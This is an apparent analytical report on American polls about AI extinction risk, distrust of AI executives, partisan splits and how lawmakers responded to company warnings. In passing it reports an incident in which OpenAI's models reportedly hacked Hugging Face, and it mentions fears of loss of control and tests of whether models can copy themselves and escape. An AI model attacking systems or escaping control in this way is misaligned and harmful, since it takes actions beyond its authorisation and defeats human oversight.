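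Among people who picked a side, self-interest beat public interest by nearly five to one in June, whereas sincerity beat marketing by about two to one in September. The "equal" and "not sure" options took up almost half of the answers, but extra options cannot easily explain a reversal that large. The wording might explain some of it, since the self-interest answer included a supporting argument, that companies shape rules to "favor established players and block competition". The full story of the Hugging Face attack also came out between the two polls and may have made the warnings seem more sincere.

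The main reason is probably that the questions were about different things. A warning is a claim about the world, while a proposed regulation would change who makes money. People can believe Amodei about the danger and still expect Anthropic's lobbyists to write a law that favors Anthropic. If so, the charge of regulatory capture has reached far more of the public than the criticism that the warnings are hype.

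Young adults were the most suspicious of the proposals. Among people aged 18 to 29, 53% told Verasight that the companies mainly wanted to benefit themselves, compared with 39% of those aged 65 and over. The older group was not much more trusting. They were more likely than young adults to say they were unsure, and only 8% said the companies mainly wanted to protect the public.

### Distrust and belief in the same person

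Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reported that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Seventy-four percent of Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and 73% are concerned about the same danger that several of those people describe. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans belong to both groups.

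This combination makes sense if people expect companies to understate dangers. Someone who thinks car makers hide defects will still take a recall seriously, because a dishonest car maker would have kept quiet. Many Americans do seem to expect concealment from businesses that use AI. For the spring edition of the same survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone in March, and 76% said that businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about how they use AI. If people with that suspicion hear an executive admit to a danger, they may conclude that the truth is at least as bad.

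An AI company's warning gains credibility as a statement against interest only among listeners who think it hurts the company. A pollster could measure how many do by asking whether such warnings help or harm the companies that issue them. The nearest available figure is the 26% in the Politico poll, which suggests that listeners who see the warnings as advertising are the smaller group.

Distrust of AI executives can also be a reason to fear AI, whatever the executives say. A dangerous technology is more dangerous in the hands of careless or greedy people, so someone who thinks badly of the executives should expect worse from AI. After Zuckerberg published a long, optimistic manifesto about superintelligence in August 2026, TechCrunch editor Russell Brandom responded that "the fact that Zuckerberg isn’t worried makes me more worried" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

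If many people reason like Brandom, much of the 47% overlap is unrelated to any credibility effect. Another result gives some support to this reading. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which possibility concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Amodei and Altman, by contrast, have lately put much of their emphasis on losing control of AI systems.

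"Trust" may also mean different things to different respondents. One person with no trust in AI leaders may think they lie, while another thinks they tell the truth about a danger they are not competent to handle. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) comes closest to separating these two views. In March and April, the firm had 1,087 adults answer open questions aloud and then sorted the transcripts. One question quoted Musk's claim that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked whether respondents trusted him to manage the risk.

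Musk's warning resonated with many participants, but a majority did not trust him to manage the danger. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building AI while warning about it. A significant minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most to manage it. The firm does not report how many people found the warning convincing, and because everyone heard the quotation before answering, the answers cannot show whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

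Many people who suspect the companies' motives still support the policies those companies ask for. In the June survey, 81% of respondents told Verasight that the federal government should be able to block the release of a risky AI system, and 89% wanted outside evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release. Amodei asked for much the same in his June essay. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 24% of Americans both favoured the power to block a release and thought that companies propose rules mainly for their own benefit. Support is probably less firm than these figures suggest, because the policy question had no "not sure" option.

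### Amodei is a stranger to half the country

Many people who distrust "the leaders of AI companies" are not familiar with Dario Amodei, the leader who has warned most. In April 2026, 50% of 2,000 adults said they were not familiar with him, 24% had no feelings about him either way, 12% viewed him favourably and 13% unfavourably (Verasight, *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026). Sam Altman was better known and, on balance, less liked. 31% were not familiar with him, 18% viewed him favourably and 28% unfavourably (Verasight, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026).

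In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March which companies they had heard of. Seventy-four percent had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI, while at least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Fewer than 2% claimed to recognize Moros, a fictional company on the list, so respondents were not ticking every box. Recognition of Anthropic was 20 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less.

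These figures predate the slowdown essay and Anthropic's stock-market listing, and more people have probably heard of Amodei since. But in early 2026, his essays could have influenced much of the public only indirectly, through headlines about what "AI leaders" or "experts" fear. Those readers had no opinion of Amodei to help them judge the warning. The educated and politically engaged people who did know Anthropic are closer to the elites its essays seem to be written for.

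Some of the worst ratings are also hard to interpret because few people recognize the executives. In August, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked just over 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". TechSpot reports that Nadella of Microsoft came first of nine executives with 35%, followed by Altman with 31%, Musk with 30% and Zuckerberg with 29%. Amodei had 24%, ahead of only two executives, both from the data company Palantir.

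Only 24% of respondents said they trusted Amodei, despite his years of talking about responsibility, but some of the others may never have heard of him. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives "don't trust" figures for several of the same executives, and in each case the "trust" and "don't trust" figures add up to exactly 100%, so respondents who had never heard of an executive seem to have had no way to say so. If half of the respondents did not know Amodei and all of them chose "don't trust", then about half of those who knew him trusted him. The real proportion is probably lower, since some respondents would trust a stranger by default, but we cannot tell from the poll whether young people dislike an executive or have never heard of them.

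The ranking also doesn't show that warning about AI makes people trust an executive less. Nadella, who said in 2023 that human-level AI did not worry him, came first, but Altman and Musk, who had both warned of extreme dangers, came next. Altman's score is more surprising because the poll appeared soon after the news that his company's models had hacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic does much better in ratings of company reputation. In May, Axios (2026) reported that it ranked 15th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a list of highly visible brands ordered by reputation. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this was Anthropic's first year on the list and that its score differed by only one point between Republicans and Democrats. OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans. These scores probably reflect the views of people who know a company well enough to rate it, so Anthropic could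 rank high even if half the country has never heard of it.

Anthropic's good reputation may owe more to its refusal of certain military uses than to its warnings. Slingshot Strategies told respondents that Anthropic would not let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had then blacklisted the company and signed with OpenAI. People in both parties praised the refusal, and some treated the blacklisting as proof that Anthropic was right. "Anthropic should get a medal," said a 27-year-old Democrat from Ohio. Losing the government as a customer is a costly signal that anyone can understand, whereas few people can judge what a six-week delay to a training run costs. However, the question described the episode in terms favorable to Anthropic, and most respondents had little to say about individual AI companies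 when asked about them without such a description.

### Executives, officials and scientists

More Americans favor the government than AI companies to make decisions about AI safety, but many say they don't know enough to choose. In a June Verasight survey, 30% trusted the US government more to decide whether a model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. On disputes over AI safety in general, 49% wanted the government to have the final say and 15% wanted the companies to.

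The tech industry can rank first when a poll lists parts of the government separately. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About six in ten therefore still wanted some part of government in charge. The CNBC poll of young adults also offered an independent expert body as a choice. TechSpot reports that 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules and 36% wanted the expert body.

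The preference for government does not imply much confidence in politicians. NBC News found in March that voters trusted neither party to deal with the problems AI will create, according to The Washington Times (2026). Asking people who should decide also doesn't measure whom they believe. They may want officials to make the rules because officials answer to voters, and still think that engineers at Anthropic know more about what the models can do.

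Scientists who work on AI attract some of the same suspicion as executives. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Dror Walter and colleagues found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence and especially worried that their work would have unintended consequences. Opinions of AI scientists were less divided by party than opinions of climate scientists. Many AI scientists work for AI companies, and the public may not distinguish them from those who don't. The earlier arithmetic may therefore overstate an independent scientist's advantage over an executive.

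A pollster could test whether the source of a warning about AI matters by attributing the same warning to Amodei, to a university scientist or to nobody. Verasight ran a similar test in June, though of a policy rather than a warning. It described a bill that would make AI companies hand 50% of their stock to a public fund, and identified the sponsor as Senator Bernie Sanders to half of its sample and only as "a Senator" to the other half. Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it, a gap about the size that chance alone could produce.

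### The reasons people give

In 2023, researchers asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement, and asked those who disagreed to explain why. About 31% disagreed. Of those, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet. Smaller groups thought that humans would always control AI or that its benefits were more important, and about 3% called the idea science fiction.

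People who rejected the warning mostly disputed what it said, and none of their main objections was about the signatories, even though the hype critique was already in the press that summer. Perhaps this was because they saw only a sentence and weren't thinking about its authors. More people will say they suspect marketing when a question mentions it, as Politico's did, than when they have to think of it themselves.

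Some of the disagreement also came from the statement's wording. Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, or asked why it left out climate change. Some of them might still have supported efforts to make AI safer. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems came first (43% versus 28%), but the researchers had not predicted this difference and the groups were small.

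Explanations like these are weak evidence of what shaped someone's opinion. People often do not know why they believe something, so they give pollsters a reason that sounds sensible. A man who dismisses AI risk because he dislikes Musk may say that climate change is more urgent. A woman who first heard about extinction from a report on Amodei's essay may credit the Hugging Face attack because she has forgotten the essay. The sleeper effect would make this kind of mistake common. Asking Americans whether AI executives had influenced their views would therefore give an unreliable count, which would probably be too low.

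The cause of the distrust is equally uncertain. Fortune (2026) argued in August that Amodei's habit of confronting AI's dangers directly may be turning users against AI. Its example was an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked, "Can AI be trusted?" Altman said he had thought it was satire. In a post the same month, quoted by Common Dreams, Amodei called the public's view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He attributed it to decades of suspicion towards companies, governments and the tech industry, and doubted that any publicity campaign could reverse it.

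One older poll supports Amodei's account, though its sponsor campaigns against big technology companies. *TOP National CEO Poll June 2025* (Tech Oversight Project, 2025) found that 67% of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of Amazon's Jeff Bezos and 22% had a favourable one. Bezos is not known for warning that AI could kill everyone, so an executive can become that unpopular without giving such warnings. Amodei's warnings could still have lowered or raised people's trust in him, but a single poll cannot show which, because it does not measure how much people would have trusted him if he had not given them.

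## Public opinion before and after the major warnings

In April 2023, before the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement, the polling firm YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov asked again in April 2026, the figure was 45%. According to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

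Few pollsters have asked the same questions about AI for long, and the research and data website Our World in Data calls comparable long-run figures "rare". Comparing answers to different questions is risky, as the gap between Jain's and Politico's figures for extinction showed.

YouGov first asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Concern was slightly lower that November (YouGov, 2023). It had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to the trade site MarketingProfs, and YouGov found little change the following March. YouGov (2025) found that concern had risen to 43% in June 2025, and YouGov (2026) put it at 45%.

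Three other organizations have asked broader questions more than once. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a yearly survey with Bentley University, tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys from the same year. The table lists the repeated questions, with a dash where the published trend figures don't include a sample size.

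| Question | Pollster | Interviews | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| | YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| | YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| | MarketingProfs, from YouGov | 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| | YouGov | 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| | YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
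| | YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |
| The same, by ideology | YouGov | 2023 | – | Liberals 42%, conservatives 45% |
| | YouGov | September 2026 | – | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 12–18 December 2022 | – | 38% |
| | Pew Research Center | 31 July–6 August 2023 | – | 52% |
| | Pew Research Center | 12–18 August 2024 | – | 51% |
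| | Pew Research Center | 9–15 June 2025 | – | 50% |
| | Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 2023 | – | 40% |
| | Gallup | 2025 | – | 31% |
| | Gallup | 2026 | – | 39% |
| AI will be bad for the US over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 | 42% |
| | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 | 40% |
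| Oppose new data centers nearby | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 | 49% |
| | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 | 61% |

### How much polls differ by chance

A poll of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, meaning that about 95% of such polls taken at the same time would fall within 2.5 points of the truth. The difference between two polls includes the errors of both, which partly cancel out, so its margin is the square root of 2 times as large, or about 3.6 points. A rise from 43% to 46% could therefore be due to chance.

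YouGov's polls are usually less precise than that. Its April 2026 poll sampled 1,099 people and had a margin of error of 3.8 points after weighting to resemble the population. Two polls with that margin have to differ by about 5.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall from 43% to 36% during 2024 and the rise to 45% by April 2026 were therefore probably real. The change from 43% in June 2025 to 45% in April 2026, a period that includes Amodei's January essay, is too small to interpret.

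Comparing many poll results will also turn up some apparent changes that are due to chance. YouGov's seven national readings make 21 possible pairs, and even if opinion had never changed, about one pair would be expected to differ by more than its margin of error.

Annenberg reduced the noise in its comparison by interviewing mostly the same people twice. Someone who is always gloomy about technology will be gloomy in both surveys, which adds little noise to the measured change. For the 1,241 people who took part both times, the margin of error on the change in expected harm was 3.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the two full samples. By either method, the fall in pessimism was small enough that it could be due to chance.

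But opposition to new local data centers rose by 12 points in those four months, far more than chance could explain. Opinions about AI can therefore change quickly, and Annenberg's survey could detect such a change. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview between the two surveys, and Amodei published his June essay around the time of the second. Neither seems to have made Americans more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. But the survey had no question about extinction, so it could have missed a change in that belief.

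Margins of error don't cover errors caused by a question's wording. In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, the question about extinction followed one that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought this might have made people more likely to say they were worried. YouGov therefore ran a second poll that left out that introduction and first let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The share who said they were worried was again 46%.

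That second poll also gave reasons to be cautious about the AI figure. Only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI, which is just one way it could happen. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, a tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general outcome that includes it. Naming AI probably worries some people who would not otherwise be concerned. This bias should be similar in each poll as long as the question stays the same, so the changes are easier to trust than the levels. AI also ranked only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

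### The extinction statement of May 2023

An *event study* compares opinion just before and just after a dated event and treats the difference as the event's effect. This is reasonable only if opinion would otherwise have stayed about the same, which is more plausible over a week than over seven months.

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between Pew's polls of December 2022 and summer 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The second poll began two months after the statement, but the two polls don't isolate its effect. Pew took the first one two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the interval also includes the months in which much of the public first tried a chatbot, as well as the March letter calling for a six-month pause. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share who had heard "a lot" about AI grew from 26% to 33% over the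 same interval, while the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 10%.

YouGov's series starts after both ChatGPT and the pause letter, and its figures fell from 46% in April to 43% in November. With samples of 20,810 and 1,989, the margin of error for that difference is about 3 points after a rough allowance for weighting, so the fall may or may not be real. These numbers are hard to reconcile with a lasting rise of several points unless something else was pushing concern down. The simplest explanation for both series is that most of the new alarm came before the extinction statement. But Pew and YouGov asked different questions, so general concern could have kept rising while fear of extinction did not.

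A short-lived effect would not appear in either series. If the statement raised concern by 5 points in early June and half of the remaining increase faded each month, about a tenth of a point would be left by late November. YouGov's November poll is also harder to interpret because it came three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, when AI companies were receiving heavy news coverage. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research nonprofit, had surveyed 2,444 Americans on 14 April, partly to replicate YouGov's work. Opinion before the statement is therefore well documented, and a poll from the first week of June would be more useful than another from April.

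YouGov also ran a small experiment in April that avoids the timing problem by randomly varying the wording of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments and 61% when it mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for a pause and quoted their fears. This is the right kind of test for the effect of a warning, but it needed several thousand people. With about 330 per version, a four-point gap could easily be chance.

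Even if concern had risen sharply right after the statement, the rise would have been due to more than 350 signatories, many of them academics with no stake in an AI company. Polls could not have separated Amodei's effect on opinion from Hinton's.

The clearest rise in YouGov's series came between December 2024 and June 2025, when none of Amodei's major essays appeared. Concern about extinction went from 36% to 43%, and the share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose even more, from 34% to 47%. People seem to have become more negative about AI in general, and fear of extinction may have risen as part of that shift.

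Other pollsters' figures for 2025 don't match this. Pew found almost no change, and Gallup's figure for "more harm than good" was 9 points lower than in 2023, though it rose again in 2026. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did in 2026, so its figure may leave out people who are worried but also impressed. An event study based on a single series from 2025 could have found a rise, a fall or no change, depending on the pollster.

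### Which September polls came after the essay

Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. The Politico poll reported by The Express Tribune began the next day, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for the Economist from 18 to 21 September. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports another national poll, which the Associated Press and the research group NORC released in early October. Its interviews probably followed the essay too.

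The headline figures in YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives are dated only to September, and any interviews from the first eleven days of the month would have preceded Amodei's essay. The 19-point rise among liberals is therefore good evidence that their views have changed since 2023, but it is not evidence that they reacted to the essay. Gallup's survey is annual, so it cannot isolate the effect of any particular week.

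The timing of the British polls is also a problem. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its findings to a series of warnings that week. But at least one British question, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), is dated 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and two days before Amodei's essay. The essay therefore cannot explain any increase in that poll in the share of Britons who called the end of all human life realistic.

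The polls that came afterwards are mostly hard to compare with earlier ones. In the September Economist poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In July, YouGov found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. The three questions were different, so the results can't show a trend. YouGov wrote in a September headline that concerns were "rising quickly", but even a rise on an identical question would not show what caused it.

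The July poll and the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC show how easily such comparisons can mislead. In July, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and in October 64% said it was developing "too fast", which looks like no change. But 11% of the July respondents gave no opinion about the pace, compared with almost none in October. Among people with an opinion, the share fell from 71% to 65%. The pollsters and the wording both differ, so it isn't safe to conclude from these polls either that the public was unmoved or that it had calmed down after the essay.

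Other polls from those weeks, including the Quinnipiac University Poll result on human survival and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), have no matching baseline from just before Amodei's essay. *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Both results may partly reflect reactions to the essay, but there is no way to tell how much.

The effect was also probably too small for ordinary polls to detect. Half of Americans were not familiar with Amodei in April. If a fifth of adults heard about his essay within ten days, and one in ten of those went from unconcerned to concerned, national concern would rise by 2 points. That is less than the 3.6-point margin of error for the change between two polls of 1,500 people. A pollster would need about 4,800 people in each poll to bring the margin down to 2 points, and almost 10,000 for an 80% chance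 of detecting the effect. Polls that large are expensive but possible, since YouGov's first poll in April 2023 had more than 20,000 respondents.

Even very large polls on 11 and 13 September would have measured the effect of the whole weekend's events rather than Anthropic's influence alone, because Altman and Musk backed the call the same day. People who followed the news learned that several rival companies agreed, which may be more persuasive than an essay from one of them.

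### Other reasons to worry in 2026

The Economist's July poll ended on 27 July, and its September poll began on 18 September. Several things happened in between, including the publication on 28 July of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories were not speaking officially for their companies.

By August the full story of the Hugging Face attack was also public. It could have frightened people more than any essay, because it had really happened. But most participants in the August focus groups run by Engagious had never heard of it. The attack might have changed the minds of the few who followed AI news while barely affecting a national poll. Amodei then cited it in his essay, so some people probably learned about the attack from coverage of his warning, and any change in their beliefs would be due to both together.

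Coxon, who resigned on 8 September, warned about Anthropic's conduct. Someone worried by that warning might come to believe in the danger and also think worse of the companies. A poll that asked only about extinction would record the same answer from this person as from someone Amodei had persuaded.

New models such as Claude Fable 5 could have affected public opinion even without the warnings. People who found that their software could suddenly do a colleague's work had seen for themselves that AI was powerful.

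Fears about jobs also grew. Pew found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and Gallup's figure rose from 73% to 79% in a year. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a larger increase, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Workers were much less worried about their own jobs. In YouGov's polls, 35% were concerned about losing work or pay to AI in July 2023, and 36% were in April 2026. People who have come to see AI as bad for the country may answer every question about it more pessimistically, including the one about extinction.

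People also had political reasons to change their minds. Congressional elections were approaching, and candidates in major races were arguing about data centers. President Trump opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage. In the October poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI.

One change in a poll is not enough to separate the effects of all these causes, but the trends do limit how large their combined effect could be. Between April 2023 and April 2026, measured concern about extinction fell by 1 point, with a margin of about 4, so the true change was probably between a fall of 5 points and a rise of 3. After three years of warnings from several companies, along with everything else that happened, Americans were not much more afraid of extinction than at the start. The warnings might still have prevented a lasting fall, since concern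 had dropped to 36% by the end of 2024 and might have stayed there without later warnings.

This limit applies to all the companies together. The trends give no usable estimate for Anthropic alone, before or after September. Crediting Amodei with the public's alarm relies on the timing of his essays, which fits several other explanations equally well.

### Liberals and conservatives

The separate changes among liberals and conservatives are more informative than the national average. If each of YouGov's polls included about 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, as a sample of 1,100 might, the margin of error for the change within each group would be about 10 points. The 19-point rise among liberals is well above that. The 1-point fall among conservatives is consistent with anything from a 9-point rise to an 11-point fall. The gap between the groups changed by 20 points, which is also more than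 chance would easily produce.

Some of this gap existed before the September essay. In a survey about technology in general, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end humanity. In the July poll for the Economist, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was advancing too quickly. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The gap may have widened over the summer, but the July and October polls came from different firms.

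An older poll is poor evidence that the parties later switched sides on AI risk. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked which three things were most likely to cause human extinction, and 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats named AI. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Also, 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for AI.

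AI had not become a strongly partisan subject by the spring of 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about AI regulation than about any other issue in the survey, though they were 65 points apart. In both parties, 22% said Harris would have done about the same.

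The companies' warnings may have persuaded only liberals, which would explain the split. This fits the July focus groups, where the executives' warnings did not persuade conservatives. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic. If so, the warnings had a credibility effect among liberals that the national figures understate.

The party in power could produce much the same pattern, because people tend to worry more about a dangerous technology when politicians they distrust are in charge of it. Conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals in 2023, under a Democratic president, and liberals were far more concerned in 2026, under a Republican one. Conservatives should then have become calmer once Trump took office, yet their figure barely moved, perhaps because frightening news offset the partisan effect. If the news raised everyone's concern by 9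 points, and partisanship raised liberals' concern by another 10 and lowered conservatives' by 10, the result would be exactly the figures YouGov found. This doesn't prove the explanation, since two adjustable effects can be made to fit any two changes. But it shows that conservatives' answers could have stayed nearly the same even if the warnings reached them.

Fear of losing work may also explain some of the gap. Annenberg found in the spring that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or hours to AI. But Republicans have turned against new data centers as fast as Democrats have. Their opposition rose from 39% to 54% between Annenberg's two surveys, while Democrats' rose from 57% to 69%. People can judge a local data center without trusting a chief executive, whereas almost everything the public knows about extinction risk comes from somebody's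 warning. Distrust of the people giving the warnings is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, though conservatives might distrust scientists or journalists on this subject as much as they distrust Amodei.

The essay may even have widened the split by provoking a reply. Republicans who listened to Trump in September learned that their president opposed what the AI executives were asking for. If this made some of them less worried, and Trump would not have spoken up without the executives' call, then the warning indirectly reduced their worry. The credibility effect among those Republicans would be negative compared with a world in which Amodei had kept quiet.

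## What officials and lawmakers did after hearing the companies

Polls of the public cannot show what politicians believe about AI risk or why they act. Politicians are also hard to survey, because there are only 535 members of Congress and one president, and they and their staff seldom answer surveys. They often hear from the companies in private, and they choose their public words for effect. A senator who calls AI a threat to humanity may believe it or may want votes for a bill, while a president who calls the threat a hoax may be secretly worried and unwilling to alarm investors.

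Political scientists often study single decisions by *process tracing*. They list the steps by which a suspected cause would have led to the decision, then check whether documents confirm each one. If a company's warning changed a policy, some official must have heard it, come to believe something new, argued for action for that reason and acted. The explanation fails if the official had decided before the warning came out. A memo in which staff gave the warning as their reason would strongly support the explanation, but not finding one is only weak evidence against it, because few such memos become public.

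Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a chief executive's testimony led a senator to propose a law, and the law resembles what the executive asked for. If the resemblance had an 80% chance of occurring with the testimony's influence and a 50% chance without it, because other people were proposing the same thing, the researcher's estimate should rise only to about 41%. A citation of the testimony in the bill can be much stronger evidence, depending on how likely an unpersuaded senator would be to cite it. If a persuaded senator would have a 30% chance of citing it and an unpersuaded one a 3% chance, the estimate rises from 30% to 81%. But senators like to quote anyone who supports a bill they already wanted. If an unpersuaded senator would have a 20% chance of citing the testimony, the estimate rises only to 39%.

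### What the companies told Congress

Sam Altman's first appearance before Congress, on 16 May 2023, shows how easily discussion of an extinction warning can shift to another subject. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman responded by discussing jobs. Another witness, the AI critic Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, though he signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

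His requests were more specific. He wanted a new agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and safety standards with tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Senators were friendly, and Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". But IBM's Christina Montgomery, testifying beside Altman, opposed a new agency and wanted government to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

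Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He sorted the dangers by how soon they might arrive, and placed the possibility that highly autonomous AI could threaten humanity in the most distant group. He spent most of his time on a nearer danger, that AI systems might within two or three years fill in the missing steps that stop most people from making biological weapons. He asked for better security for chips and models, a testing regime, and money for the government's work on measuring what AI can do.

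In September 2023, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework that would have an independent body license advanced models. The hearings may have influenced the framework, which came after them and is close to Altman's proposal. But Marcus had also asked for an agency, and Amodei had testified beside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two eminent academics who were at least as worried as he was. It is therefore unclear whether the senators needed to hear these views from a company. The executives' one distinctive contribution was to show that a licensing law would have some support in the industry.

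Altman had dropped that support by May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Opponents of such a requirement could now quote him against senators who had relied on his authority in 2023. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. They did so even though Altman had changed his position, so their concern by then evidently did not depend on his.

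Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified on 25 June 2025 to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He said he expected extremely powerful systems by the end of 2026, and that misuse and accidents were both national security matters. He also argued for federal testing and chip export controls. Jill Tokuda, a committee member and Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a country could lose control of an AI, leaving the world to deal with it as an independent actor. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act".

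Tokuda's question is better evidence of a change in Congress than Altman's friendly reception in 2023, because she raised loss of control herself. It is still poor evidence of Anthropic's influence, because another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, also warned about superintelligence, and members usually arrive with questions their staff have written in advance. Clark had chosen, or accepted, a hearing about why American AI must lead, so a member could leave it more afraid of AI and more determined that the United States should build it first.

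Lawmakers seem to quote the companies most readily about jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has repeatedly cited Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Sanders worried about workers long before he heard of Amodei, so he is probably citing him to support a view he already held. The quotation also omits the more extreme part of Amodei's message.

### What influential people hear outside Congress

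Executives also give their warnings to invited audiences. In early 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, whose members include many current and former officials. CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* records about 150 people in the room and 350 online. That is a large audience among people who make foreign policy, though tiny by television standards.

Michael Froman, the Council's president, asked at what level of Anthropic's safety scale the risk became "existential". Amodei explained the second and third levels but did not say which level, if any, would correspond to human extinction. He said a model at the third level could guide an unskilled person through work on biological or chemical weapons that now takes a doctorate in virology. That could increase the number of people able to do such damage from tens of thousands to tens of millions. He thought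 Anthropic's models might reach that level within the year.

This is a sensible way to talk to people who already know how governments handle dangerous pathogens. But it could also have left a listener much more worried about terrorists than about AI systems escaping human control. Someone convinced only of the danger from terrorists could reasonably conclude that a trustworthy company with good filters should keep building AI.

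Froman had also asked Amodei about the cynical view that the talk of a mission was "all marketing". Amodei pointed to research with no early commercial value and to a delay of about six months in releasing the first version of Claude. The exchange suggests that influential listeners wonder about companies' motives, as the public does, but can ask the executive in person. No public record shows how many of them found his answer satisfactory.

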